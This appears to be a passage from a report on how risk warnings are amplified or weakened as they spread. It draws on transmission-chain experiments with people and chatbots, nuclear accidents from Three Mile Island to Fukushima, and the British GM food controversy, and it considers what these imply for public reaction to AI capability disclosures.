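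From that even start, negative statements came to make up 74% of the positive and negative statements in the nuclear messages and 65% in the food messages, averaged over all positions. The share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains. Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics. However, their direct test found no significant difference between the two rises, so the data support only the weaker claim that the nuclear messages were more negative overall. Even that may not be due to dread, because the topics differ in many other ways and most participants had presumably heard of Chernobyl beforehand. Participants' own sense of the danger rose by about the same amount for both topics.

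The best predictor of a message's negativity was the negativity of the previous message. People who said they knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages, but this effect was not statistically significant in the nuclear chains alone. Their own opinions also seemed to change less in response to an alarming message.

The experiment also tested whether returning to the original documents would correct the messages. Every chain split in two at the sixth position. In one branch the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message, and in the other the sixth person also read the original documents. The rate of distorted statements was 20% in the branch with the documents, compared with 61% in the other. But in the nuclear chains the messages stayed about as negative as before. Jagiello and Hills suggest that the fifth person's message had already primed readers to notice the worrying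 half of a balanced text. With only seven nuclear chains, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, a company that responds to an uproar by pointing people back to its technical report will probably do more to correct factual errors than to reduce alarm.

### What a single line of people leaves out

Chain experiments require every participant to pass something on, so they cannot measure how much a warning weakens when people stay silent. Outside the laboratory, many people who hear a warning say nothing, and the case of radon suggests how much that silence can weaken a risk signal.

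Results differ in experiments that let people choose whether to send a warning. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours in a network, and an informant could know that a disaster was coming. Safe signals spread faster, so false reassurances outpaced true warnings. In a similar game, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurance again spread further in the first round, but true warnings did better in later ones. The players could presumably learn from a disaster in an earlier round, whereas the public seldom gets such clear evidence about an AI system.

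People usually hear news from more than one person. *It happened to a friend of a friend* modelled whether a rumour keeps its attribution to a credible "friend of a friend" as it spreads. When each person heard the rumour from only one other, that detail could at best hold steady. When each person heard it from at least three others, the detail could persist over long chains. The triclosan chains may therefore overstate how much information is lost as a warning spreads through a society.

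Much online communication consists of sharing posts unaltered rather than retelling them. *From Storytelling to Facebook* tests sharing and retelling separately. In its retelling experiment, 1,080 British participants in chains of three passed on negative content better than a neutral version of the same story, which supports the earlier results with a much larger sample.

The chains also had no journalists to ask an expert for a second opinion and no platform software to choose which version people saw first. Participants had little at stake. The triclosan participants received €15 each, the Warwick participants had a chance to win a £20 voucher, and nobody had to decide whether to keep a child home from school or sell shares. These experiments can show in which direction a message tends to change, but not how large a public response will be.

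### Chatbots as links in the chain

Many people now read news summarised by a language model. The earliest results suggested that models change messages in similar ways to people, though the two may differ. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories that other researchers had already tested on people, and asked it to summarise its own summaries. Like the human participants, it retained threats best. In a report on an invented running shoe, the warning that a strap could cause sprained ankles lasted longer than neutral details and a complaint about smell. Most of the change came at the first summary. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, found the same pattern in 116 stories. ChatGPT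 condensed a story once and then barely changed it, while 55–60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new.

Those models are now outdated. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found that drift in features such as positivity and toxicity depended on the instructions and the starting text as well as the model. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an earlier telephone game with GPT-3.5 under three sets of instructions, one of which removed every demand for accuracy to test how the model changes a message by default. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion increased with the length of translation chains.

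In the most detailed recent experiment, *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, each told only to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One text was a 195-word news story about library renovations with 26 marked details. After 100 steps, it was about 50 words long and retained roughly nine of the details. The name of the city always survived, and the $4.7 million cost usually did. Hedges and quotations mostly vanished within one to three steps. A final request to write the story up for a human reader restored almost nothing, because the model had only the shortened text to work from.

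Ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from timid to dogmatic, all ended near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, even though hedges were removed. Cautious findings therefore sounded firmer and extravagant claims milder, so a reader could hardly tell which had started out cautious.

Emotional tone changed less predictably. Anxious posts about a career change were still recognisably anxious after 100 steps in 96% of chains. When the model then rewrote them for a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and more than half were hopeful. This looks like attenuation, the opposite of what Acerbi and Stubbersfield saw in 2023, but the texts and instructions differed too much to show that newer models produce calmer writing. Another result suggests amplification: human readers of a much-relayed text about a controversial campus speaker rated safety as more important than readers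 of the original did. None of these texts was a warning about a technology, so nobody yet knows whether chatbots on balance amplify or attenuate news of an AI capability jump.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested the texts on about 200 readers each. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Readers noticed that the shorter story told them less. Yet readers of the sweetener texts rated the relayed versions as more credible than the originals, and the confidence expressed in them as more appropriate.

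### One statement, several retellings

Suppose an AI laboratory publishes this statement: "At our Lyon laboratory, the model took control of 14 of 20 hospital networks. The networks were replicas with no security staff, and the model started with an employee's password." The caveats in the second sentence make the result less alarming.

The triclosan chains lost one in five statements at each retelling. At that rate, each caveat has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five retellings, and the chance that both survive is about one in nine if they disappear independently. The nuclear and food chains lost about 36% of statements at each retelling, which would reduce the chance that both survive to about one in 90. The odds may be even lower, because reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones.

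Which caveats people pass on probably depends on what they already believe about AI. Among people who fear it, the fifth version might be that a French company's AI can take over hospitals and switch off the ventilators. Nobody at the laboratory mentioned ventilators, but people in the chains often added details, and this one fits the group's fears. Among people who think AI companies exaggerate, the fifth version might be that a company gave its AI the password to a pretend hospital and then boasted that it got in. That version keeps both caveats in some form, because they suit the tellers, but drops the success rate of 14 out of 20.

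A chain of chatbots would more likely produce something like "At a Lyon laboratory, an AI model took control of 14 of 20 hospital networks." The place and probably the numbers survive, and the tone is calm. Every fact comes from the original, but a reader would now think the hospitals were real.

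## Case evidence from nuclear accidents

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the standard example of an accident that did little physical harm but had large social consequences. Official sources contradicted one another from the first day, so people received incompatible messages before anyone had distorted them by retelling. In the laboratory studies, by contrast, each chain of retellings began with one fixed set of documents.

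The Three Mile Island accident began at about four in the morning on Wednesday 28 March. A valve that should have closed stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light led the operators to think the valve was shut, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor core melted. Almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. Some later studies found more cancer near the plant and others did not, and none proved that the accident was the cause.

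### Five days of conflicting statements

On the first day, the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, repeated an assurance from the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, that everything was under control. Hours later he had to retract it. *TMI-2*, a chronology by the local campaign group TMIA, quotes him admitting that the situation was "more complex" than the company had first suggested and complaining that it had given out conflicting information.

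By Friday the disagreement was between government bodies. Pennsylvania's radiation officials told the governor, Richard Thornburgh, that measured radiation levels called for no protective action. That morning the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, recommended that pregnant women and young children leave, because he was worried about what the reactor might release next. Both positions were defensible, since the state's measurements covered only the radiation already outside the plant. At about 12:30 Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. By that evening much of the core had already melted, though nobody outside the plant knew it yet. Walter Cronkite, perhaps the most trusted newsreader in the country, spoke on CBS that night of a "remote but very real possibility of a nuclear meltdown", according to Dickinson College's history of the accident.

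Some NRC officials then began to worry that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could explode. Overheated metal in the core had reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, some of which had collected at the top of the reactor vessel. Hydrogen can't burn without oxygen, but the officials calculated that radiation was splitting water and producing enough oxygen for an explosion. They relied on this calculation even though an employee of the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, and some of the NRC's own staff had given them the correct answer. The commissioners began drafting new evacuation advice. On Sunday, several national laboratories and two rival reactor builders confirmed that the oxygen could not accumulate. According to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the public never fully understood that the fear had been groundless, partly because the NRC made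 no effort to announce its mistake.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found no systematic cover-up. It did find that the company had played down the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious, and that the NRC had later been a source of exaggerated stories and was slow to confirm good news. The early reassurances understated the damage to the reactor, and the weekend's warnings overstated the danger to people outside. The NRC later explained the conflicting reports about evacuation by saying that the press had many sources at a time when knowledge was changing quickly, which is true but leaves out the NRC's own part in the confusion.

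The authorities tried to reduce the confusion by making one NRC official, Harold Denton, the sole source of information. Communication between the plant, the governor and the White House improved. But reporters were used to checking facts with several people and disliked the restriction. The state also almost stopped giving local officials useful information. The President's Commission reports that calls about the bubble flooded county emergency offices on Saturday night. Staff there had to learn about the plant mainly from the news.

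### Who left, and what it cost

Far more people left than the governor had advised to go. *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980) reports an NRC-funded telephone survey of about 1,500 households, which indicated that some 144,000 people, 39% of those living within 15 miles, had left. They travelled 100 miles on average and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives. Other surveys produced somewhat larger estimates. NIRS, an anti-nuclear organisation, calculates that only about 3,400 people would have left if the advice had been followed exactly, while TMIA puts the number at 5,000. Based on the 144,000 estimate, about 29 to 42 people left for each person the governor had advised to leave.

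This looks like a clear case of amplification, though not necessarily of panic. Families tend to travel together, and parents who hear that a toddler should leave may doubt that a seven-year-old is safe. Officials were also hurriedly preparing evacuation plans for 10 and 20 miles around the plant. The NRC had required a plan for only two miles, and none of the communities within five miles had an evacuation plan. The NRC had given emergency planning a low priority, apparently in part to avoid raising public concern about nuclear safety, and this earlier attenuation made the later alarm harder to manage.

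The local economic damage was modest. Budnitz estimated a net loss of $9 million within 15 miles of the plant and an average cost of $198 per household that evacuated. Farming and tourism suffered most, but business soon returned to normal. Nearly all the evacuees were home within three weeks. Investigators considered mental stress the accident's main health effect.

The regulatory effects lasted much longer. The NRC lists new requirements for equipment and operator training, emergency drills several times a year, immediate notification of significant events, and at least two resident inspectors for each plant. The industry also set up an organisation to police itself. These changes addressed a real problem. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar valve failure had started the same sequence at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. That reactor was at 9% power and its operators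 noticed the open valve after 20 minutes, so little happened. Babcock & Wilcox's engineers recognised the danger, but the company failed to warn its other customers clearly. Davis-Besse revealed much the same weakness as Three Mile Island, but almost nobody outside the industry heard about it.

### Reactor orders had already collapsed

Reactor orders in the United States began to decline before the accident at Three Mile Island, though popular accounts often blame the accident for ending reactor construction there. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the NRC, reports that utilities ordered 23 reactors in 1971, 39 in 1972 and a record 44 in 1973. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered 11 in total, fewer than three a year. By late 1975 they had postponed 122 of the 191 projects then planned or under way and cancelled nine.

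The main cause was financial. The 1973 oil crisis raised fuel prices and worsened inflation, which made borrowing more expensive, while a recession slowed the growth in demand for electricity. These conditions hurt the reactor business more than the coal plant business because reactors cost more to build. In 1973 the government forecast more than 1,000 reactors by 2000. In 1978, before the accident, it forecast at most 500 and perhaps only 200.

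The accident therefore can't explain the fall in new orders, though it may have prevented a recovery. It probably did more harm to projects that utilities had already ordered or started. Utilities cancelled 52 reactors between 1980 and 1984. New safety requirements lengthened construction, which added to interest costs. But high interest rates and weak demand would have stopped some of these projects anyway, and the cancellation figures alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

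Opposition was also well organised before 1979. Most Americans readily accepted nuclear power in the 1950s and early 1960s, and in a 1956 poll 69% said they would not fear a plant in their community. Walker traces the change to disputes about fallout from bomb tests, heated water from power stations, routine radiation and, from 1971, emergency cooling systems. The Union of Concerned Scientists had only 200 to 300 members, but two of them, the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, had studied what would happen if a core overheated. Dissatisfied with their press coverage, they recruited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in 1972. By one estimate, print coverage of nuclear issues grew by 400% between 1972 and 1976.

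*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a utility that hides it, opened in more than 600 cinemas twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident. In the film, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. When the accident happened, reporters had experts to call and audiences had a story that seemed to fit. This preparation wasn't enough by itself to draw attention to an accident, since the same critics were active at the time of the Davis-Besse incident, which attracted little.

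### Chernobyl and the price of silence

At Three Mile Island, officials gave too many different accounts of the accident. After the Chernobyl reactor in Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for almost three days. It evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat after about 36 hours, but first announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. May Day parades went ahead in Kyiv five days after the explosion.

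The Soviet authorities' initial report of two deaths at Chernobyl was roughly right about the first day, but many people abroad found an unconfirmed report of 2,000 dead more believable. About thirty plant workers and firefighters died within months. Soviet secrecy had led people to doubt even an accurate statement, and journalists had no other official source to check the rumours against. The distrust continued after the Soviet government fell. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries called mental health the largest public-health problem the accident had caused, and described people who still did not know what to believe about their own exposure.

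The physical damage was far greater than at Three Mile Island, so secrecy cannot explain the whole response. But the case undermines the idea that an authority can weaken a risk signal by withholding it, because the fallout crossed the border and the delay became part of the news.

### One accident, several national responses

The Fukushima accident allows a better comparison because every foreign government was responding to the same physical event. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors in Japan. Germany shut its oldest reactors within days and decided that summer to close the rest by 2022. Switzerland decided not to replace its plants. France kept its large fleet, Britain continued to plan new reactors, and in early 2012 American regulators approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978.

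Support for nuclear power fell in many countries, but from very different levels. In a WIN-Gallup International poll a few weeks after the accident, support had fallen from about a third to about a quarter in Germany, and from about two-thirds to just under 60% in France. The size of these drops is uncertain because respondents had to recall their earlier views. The difference in levels matters more, because a German government that defended nuclear power would have faced a large hostile majority, while a French government still had most voters on its side. In the United States, Gallup measured support at 57% both just before the accident and a year later.

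Prior politics explains much of Germany's decision. A 2002 law already provided for a gradual exit from nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in autumn 2010, so after Fukushima it could return to a familiar policy. State elections were due within weeks, and the Green Party, which had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, won the leadership of Baden-Württemberg. Organised opposition also mattered, but its separate effect is hard to test because the movement had helped create both the party and the 2002 law. The American anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s was also strong but never had a comparable party.

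In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework: A Normative Perspective on Trust?*, Bearth and Siegrist (2022) suggest that the accident reduced confidence in nuclear operators' competence, especially because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. They also suggest that German politicians then changed position partly because they feared losing the public's trust themselves. On this account, trust affected policy before anyone knew how far it would fall. This is plausible, but Bearth and Siegrist present it as an interpretation and don't compare trust in Germany with trust in France or Britain.

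The evidence about benefits is firmer. Surveys before and after the accident linked the fall in acceptance of nuclear power more strongly to a decline in its perceived benefits than to a rise in its perceived risks. An ethics committee appointed by the German government had promised that Germany could replace nuclear energy quickly, cleanly and cheaply. If that was true, people had little reason to tolerate even a small risk.

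Newspaper coverage differed between countries in the same direction as government responses. In one four-country comparison cited by Bearth and Siegrist, German and Swiss coverage emphasised the implications for domestic plants, while French and British coverage concentrated on the tsunami. The coverage may have influenced readers or reflected opinions that readers and politicians already held. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, argued that nobody could understand the recent changes in nuclear policy without studying amplification and attenuation. The differences between countries support this argument to the extent that the physical facts can't explain them. They don't show which amplification station was responsible, and Germany's history, elections and expectations about alternatives all pushed in the same direction.

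### Is lost trust a kind of damage?

Risk managers often describe falling trust as a harm that accidents cause and good communication should repair. Bearth and Siegrist call this the "trust deficit model". They compare it with the older "knowledge deficit model", in which people worried about technology only because they didn't understand it. In their view, the framework encourages the trust deficit model because it assumes a right level of concern, as Rip and Rayner had objected, and also a right person to believe. People who withhold their trust then look like a problem to be fixed.

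They propose instead studying why trust changes and helping people judge sources for themselves, which may mean encouraging scepticism. They also question how much trust has fallen, citing surveys in which confidence in scientists and many governments was stable. High trust also has drawbacks. In a review of research on floods and earthquakes, people who trusted the authorities more were less willing to take precautions. Communicators who expect to lose trust may become defensive, which can make matters worse.

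Bearth and Siegrist's argument suggests that a fall in trust can be reasonable, though they don't say so themselves and call the loss of public trust "a valid fear". At Three Mile Island, a resident who believed the company less on Thursday than on Tuesday had learned something true about it. So had anyone who trusted the NRC less after discovering that its explosion warning was wrong and that it had not said so. An analyst who counted this loss of trust only as a harm caused by the accident would overlook the good judgement behind it.

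Even a justified loss of trust can do harm, because people may ignore the next warning when it is correct. The framework's defenders can accept both points. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledge that distrust of experts can lower perceived risk as well as raise it, and that researchers don't understand well how trust is created or destroyed. Bearth and Siegrist add a reason to check whether an institution deserved trust before measuring how much it lost.

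### How long the effects lasted

Nuclear stigma has faded. In the United States, Gallup found that support for nuclear energy fell to 44% in 2016, five years after Fukushima and without a new accident, then recovered to 61% in 2025. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. The timing suggests that energy prices, climate change and demand for electricity now influence opinion at least as much as memories of accidents. This fits the finding that perceived benefits drove acceptance after Fukushima.

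Policy can outlast the public opinion that produced it. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, although 59% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month thought the exit was wrong. Other governments have reversed course. In May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law, and President Trump signed orders intended to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

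Three Mile Island is now part of the nuclear revival. The undamaged reactor on the site restarted in 1985 and closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner plans to reopen it in 2027 or 2028 to supply Microsoft's data centres. The owner has also renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center, which honours a former chief executive and conveniently drops the name "Three Mile Island".

### From reactors to AI models

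The closest parallel with an AI disclosure is the accident's signal value. Little radiation escaped in 1979, but people were alarmed to learn that neither the operators nor the regulator knew what was happening inside the reactor. A disagreement like Friday's between the state's radiation officials and the NRC's chairman could easily recur. After an AI laboratory announces a dangerous capability, one agency may correctly report that no attacks have occurred while another correctly warns that they could begin soon. The public will think the agencies contradict each other unless each explains whether it is describing attacks so far or the risk of future ones.

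Like Metropolitan Edison, an AI laboratory owns the hazard and controls most of the information about it. Its rivals, outside testers and government agencies may all comment on the model before they have access to it. Critics of AI companies have arguments ready before the news arrives, as Kendall and Ford did, so they can explain an unfamiliar event to reporters within hours. Davis-Besse suggests, however, that they may still miss a quiet disclosure.

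The nuclear cases are a poorer guide to how people would act. A nuclear accident happens at a particular place and time, so residents of Pennsylvania could see the cooling towers, judge how far away they were and leave. People can't move away from an AI model, so alarm about AI may show up less in visible behaviour such as evacuation and more in demands that governments or companies act. The alarm may also have no clear end, since there is no equivalent of a reactor cooling down or families returning home.

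Fixed sites also gave opponents of nuclear power a practical advantage, because they could challenge each plant at its licensing hearings, and construction took so many years that a delay could ruin a project. Data centres have neighbours and need permits too, but a model running in one can affect people anywhere, and copying it takes far less time than building a reactor. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island reported in about six months, which was fast for an industry that planned in decades, but an AI company can release several new models in that time.

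## Case evidence from genetically modified crops

For more than a week in February 1999, genetically modified (GM) food was the main news story in Britain, although nobody had shown that it had made anyone ill. Genetic modification means inserting a gene, often from another species, into a plant's DNA to give the plant a new trait. The main early GM crops were soya, maize and cotton that could survive weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. The news story grew out of a dispute over tests on laboratory rats rather than physical damage like that at the Three Mile Island reactor, which makes it the closest historical parallel to an AI disclosure.

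### Mad cows, mixed soya and a potato

*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament, describes a British public that was cautiously favourable towards GM food until 1996. Shoppers had accepted cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast and, more recently, a GM tomato paste sold in two supermarket chains.

Two unrelated events in 1996 changed this. In March the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, had most likely come from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The announcement damaged public confidence in official assurances about food. In the autumn, North American exporters began shipping soya and maize to Europe with GM and ordinary crops mixed together. Shoppers had been able to avoid the labelled tomato paste, but they would soon be eating unlabelled soya in many foods without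 being given a choice.

Opposition was already growing in August 1998, when Árpád Pusztai, a protein scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, appeared on the television programme *World in Action*. He had fed rats potatoes containing a snowdrop gene for a protein that is toxic to some insects. He said the rats had stunted growth and weakened immune systems, and that he would not eat such food if he had the choice. He had not yet published the work. The institute suspended him, seized his data and barred him from speaking publicly.

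The institute also issued press releases that named the wrong gene, one from the jack bean for a protein that poisons mammals. Nobody had carried out the experiment with potatoes containing that gene, but the press releases led the government's chief scientist and a cabinet minister to reassure the public that the findings were unsurprising because a known poison had been added to the potatoes.

The scientific dispute lasted more than a year. An institute audit concluded in October 1998 that the data did not support Pusztai's claims. In February 1999, 22 scientists, organised by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, defended him. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reported in June that the experiments were badly designed, included too few rats and used the wrong statistical methods. Pusztai replied that its reviewers had seen only internal reports that left out his methods.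 In October, *The Lancet* published some of the data in an article that described differences in the thickness of the rats' gut lining but did not repeat the claims about growth and immunity that had alarmed viewers.

### The newspapers take sides

The scientists' letter appeared in the *Guardian* on 12 February 1999, and GM food led the news almost everywhere. Durant and Lindsey argue that the letter triggered the uproar but did not cause it, and that another event might have triggered it just as well. The *Daily Mail* had already launched a campaign against GM food on 6 February, and the *Independent on Sunday* had launched one on 7 February. The Conservative opposition had also broken a long-standing cross-party consensus by calling for a moratorium, which the prime minister, Tony Blair, refused.

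Political correspondents wrote about a third of the news articles during the first half of 1999, and science and technology correspondents wrote a tenth. On the two days when the story broke, science correspondents wrote none. When Blair said he ate GM food and considered it safe, the *Daily Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster", while the *Daily Telegraph* reported that he had given GM foods his blessing. Durant and Lindsey found that the difference depended on whether a newspaper was campaigning. It was not simply a split between popular and serious newspapers, since the *Guardian* and the *Independent on Sunday* also ran alarming headlines. Before February, about a third of the campaigning newspapers' articles on GM food were commentary, compared with none of the others'. This is partly circular, because campaigning newspapers naturally publish more opinion. But it suggests that Freudenburg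 and colleagues found so little emotional inflation in ordinary American hazard reporting because newspapers behave differently when they are covering an event than when they have adopted a cause.

Food companies quickly dropped GM ingredients. The frozen-food chain Iceland had removed them from its own-label products in April 1998, before Pusztai's broadcast, and most of the industry had followed by early 2000. Nettleton (1999), a food scientist angry at the retreat, points out that Sainsbury's abandoned GM foods even though its labelled GM tomato paste had sold well. Poor sales of that product were evidently not the reason.

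European governments also stopped approving new GM products. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* dates this unofficial moratorium to 1999 and reports that five of the EU's 15 member countries later opposed rules that would have allowed it to end. Within about five years, GM food had gone from a supermarket novelty to a product that few British shops would sell.

### Worry fell, but the benefits did not come back

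Researchers rarely have opinion data from before an uproar, because they can't predict when one will start. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) uses data on British attitudes from before, during and after the heavy coverage of spring 1999. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell again afterwards, as the framework would predict. Perceived benefit fell and did not recover. Trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change.

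Frewer and colleagues describe perceived benefit as apparently "permanently depressed", but their paper came out only three years after the coverage, so they can show only that perceived benefit was still low when they last measured it. A comparison over time in one country also can't separate the effect of news reports from that of other events in the same months. For example, supermarkets such as Sainsbury's publicly removed GM products from their shelves, and shoppers might reasonably have concluded from this that GM food was unnecessary.

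The drop in public worry did not mean the episode was over, because people who no longer fear a product still need a reason to buy it, and a supermarket needs a reason to stock it again. Reassurance about safety addresses only the worry, which subsided anyway.

In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), Gaskell, Allum and colleagues concluded that a lack of perceived benefits mattered more to public attitudes than perceived danger. They used a 1999 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries, and grouped respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations. The table shows how many in each group wanted to encourage GM food.

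| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Wanted to encourage it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| No benefit, no risk | 6% | 27% |
| No benefit, but risk | 62% | 17% |

The percentages leave out people who were neutral or didn't know, so sceptics made up less than 62% of the whole public. Most people who saw neither benefit nor risk did not want to encourage GM food, while about half of those who saw both did. Gaskell and colleagues compare this with mobile phones, whose use grew every year despite frequent reports that they might damage the brain. People found phones useful and accepted some uncertainty about them.

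The survey can't show which belief came first. People who already dislike a technology tend to rate its risks high and its benefits low, so a general dislike of GM food could explain both answers. Frewer and colleagues also found that perceived benefit fell during the hostile coverage, so although perceived benefit may restrain amplification, amplification can also reduce it.

### Was it the media?

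The strongest evidence against blaming the newspapers comes from *Public perception of a range of potential food risks in the United Kingdom* (Kirk, Greenwood and colleagues, 2002), which surveyed 1,182 people in late 1998 about five food hazards, including GM food. It surveyed the same people again during 1999 and at the end of that year. Between the first and last surveys, GM food was the subject of one of the biggest media storms of the decade, but dread, which combined worry with the expected likelihood and seriousness of harm, hardly moved for any of the hazards. The largest change, for salmonella, was only 0.09 standard deviations from the first survey to the last.

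This result and that of Frewer and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict. If worry rose in the spring and had subsided by autumn, a comparison of late 1998 with late 1999 would show almost no change. Kirk and colleagues surveyed people in between, but they combined responses from February, April and July, which could have hidden a short peak. Only a third of the people they invited took part at the start, and about 61% of those answered each later round. Their results are evidence against a large, lasting rise in fear but are much less informative about a brief one.

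Commercial and government polls are consistent with a rise and fall in concern about GM food. Just Food reported a survey by the research company Mintel in which the share of consumers who named GM food as their greatest food worry rose from 36% in 1998 to 47% in 1999, over eight months. FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reported that concern about GM food in Food Standards Agency surveys fell from 43% in 2000 to 36% in 2002. Mintel and the agency asked different questions, so their figures don't form a single series.

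There were also signs of trouble well before the headlines. *Uncertain World*, a study of British attitudes to GM food, came out in 1997. In March 1999, after the controversy had peaked, the government's chief scientist, Sir Robert May, called it "remarkably prescient" and said he wished he had read it earlier, according to a 1999 briefing on the website of the STEPS Centre, a British research centre.

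Durant and Lindsey think the press and public opinion strengthened each other, and that editors would hardly have campaigned without expecting their readers to agree. News coverage supports part of this account. In January 1999, a quarter of newspaper articles about GM food also mentioned BSE or related subjects, but the share fell as the dispute developed its own characters and scandals. The newspapers probably did more to turn existing unease into a political issue than to create that unease. They still had considerable influence, because companies and ministers reacted to the political issue within weeks.

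### The same soya in America

American farmers adopted GM crops while Europe was rejecting them. By about 2000, GM seed accounted for more than half of US soybeans, a quarter of US maize and over 70% of US cotton, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight*. Since the crops were the same, the explanation for the different responses has to lie in the countries themselves, as with Fukushima.

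Many accounts of Europe's resistance to GM food begin with trust in regulators. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* cites two scandals that damaged it: the contamination of blood supplies with HIV and the handling of BSE. The timing of the BSE announcement fits well, since it came in the year American farmers began growing GM crops commercially. The blood scandal fits less well because it also affected the United States, Canada and Japan. Later surveys also weaken the idea that lack of trust alone kept GM food out of Europe. In the EU's Eurobarometer polls, confidence in the companies, universities and governments responsible for biotechnology fell from about 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, then rose to 50% in 2002, while the halt to approvals was still in place.

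Retailers may explain why the European reaction lasted. A few British supermarket chains could remove GM ingredients from most people's shopping by changing their own-label recipes, and once one chain had done so, the others risked looking careless. Shoppers then had no chance to eat GM food for years and see that nothing happened, while Americans kept eating it, mostly unlabelled.

Growers of GM seed produced about a third of the United States' $46 billion in food exports, so American agriculture stood to lose a great deal from public alarm. Europe had few such growers, but it did have organic farmers. Their main British organisation, the Soil Association, helped lead the opposition to GM crops and grew more popular as a result.

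Campaign groups were more successful in Europe than in the United States. Friends of the Earth organised the letter that set off the British controversy, and Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's house. American campaigners had a good story too when a laboratory study suggested in May 1999 that pollen from GM maize could kill the caterpillars of the monarch butterfly, perhaps the country's best-loved insect. The study received wide coverage, but American farmers kept planting GM crops, so a vivid scientific claim and organised opponents were not enough by themselves to stop them.

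The remaining explanation is that Americans saw more benefit in GM food. Gaskell and colleagues report that 69% of Americans considered it useful, compared with 46% of Europeans, and think this may be one of the more important reasons for the transatlantic difference. But weedkiller-resistant soya offered shoppers no more in America than in Britain, so Americans can't have learned of the benefit by eating it. Their answers may instead reflect sympathy for farmers, optimism about technology or the absence of a year of hostile headlines, in which case the higher figure is partly a result of the calmer American response.

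A comparison of two continents can't settle how much each factor contributed. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) reviews eight theoretical approaches to such differences, including social amplification, and each suggests a different explanation. The most plausible explanation for Britain's response combines three factors: people doubted official assurances after BSE, they couldn't choose to avoid modified soya because it was mixed with conventional soya, and supermarkets could drop a product that their customers would not miss.

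### Europe relaxes the rules for gene editing

The EU has now loosened its rules, but only for newer methods. Gene editing uses tools such as CRISPR, first described in 2012, to change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate law for gene-edited plants. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the law as the end of a long and complex process. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will face roughly the same rules as conventional plants. Plants with more extensive changes will stay under the strict GM rules, which require a risk assessment and authorisation. The law will apply two years after it enters into force, so not before mid-2028.

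Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a reprint of the Parliament's announcement, reports that plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide, the main traits of the first GM crops, can't use the easier route. Legislators therefore did not simply dismiss the fears of 1999 as mistaken. The announcement's examples are low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize, and shoppers might want at least the wheat.

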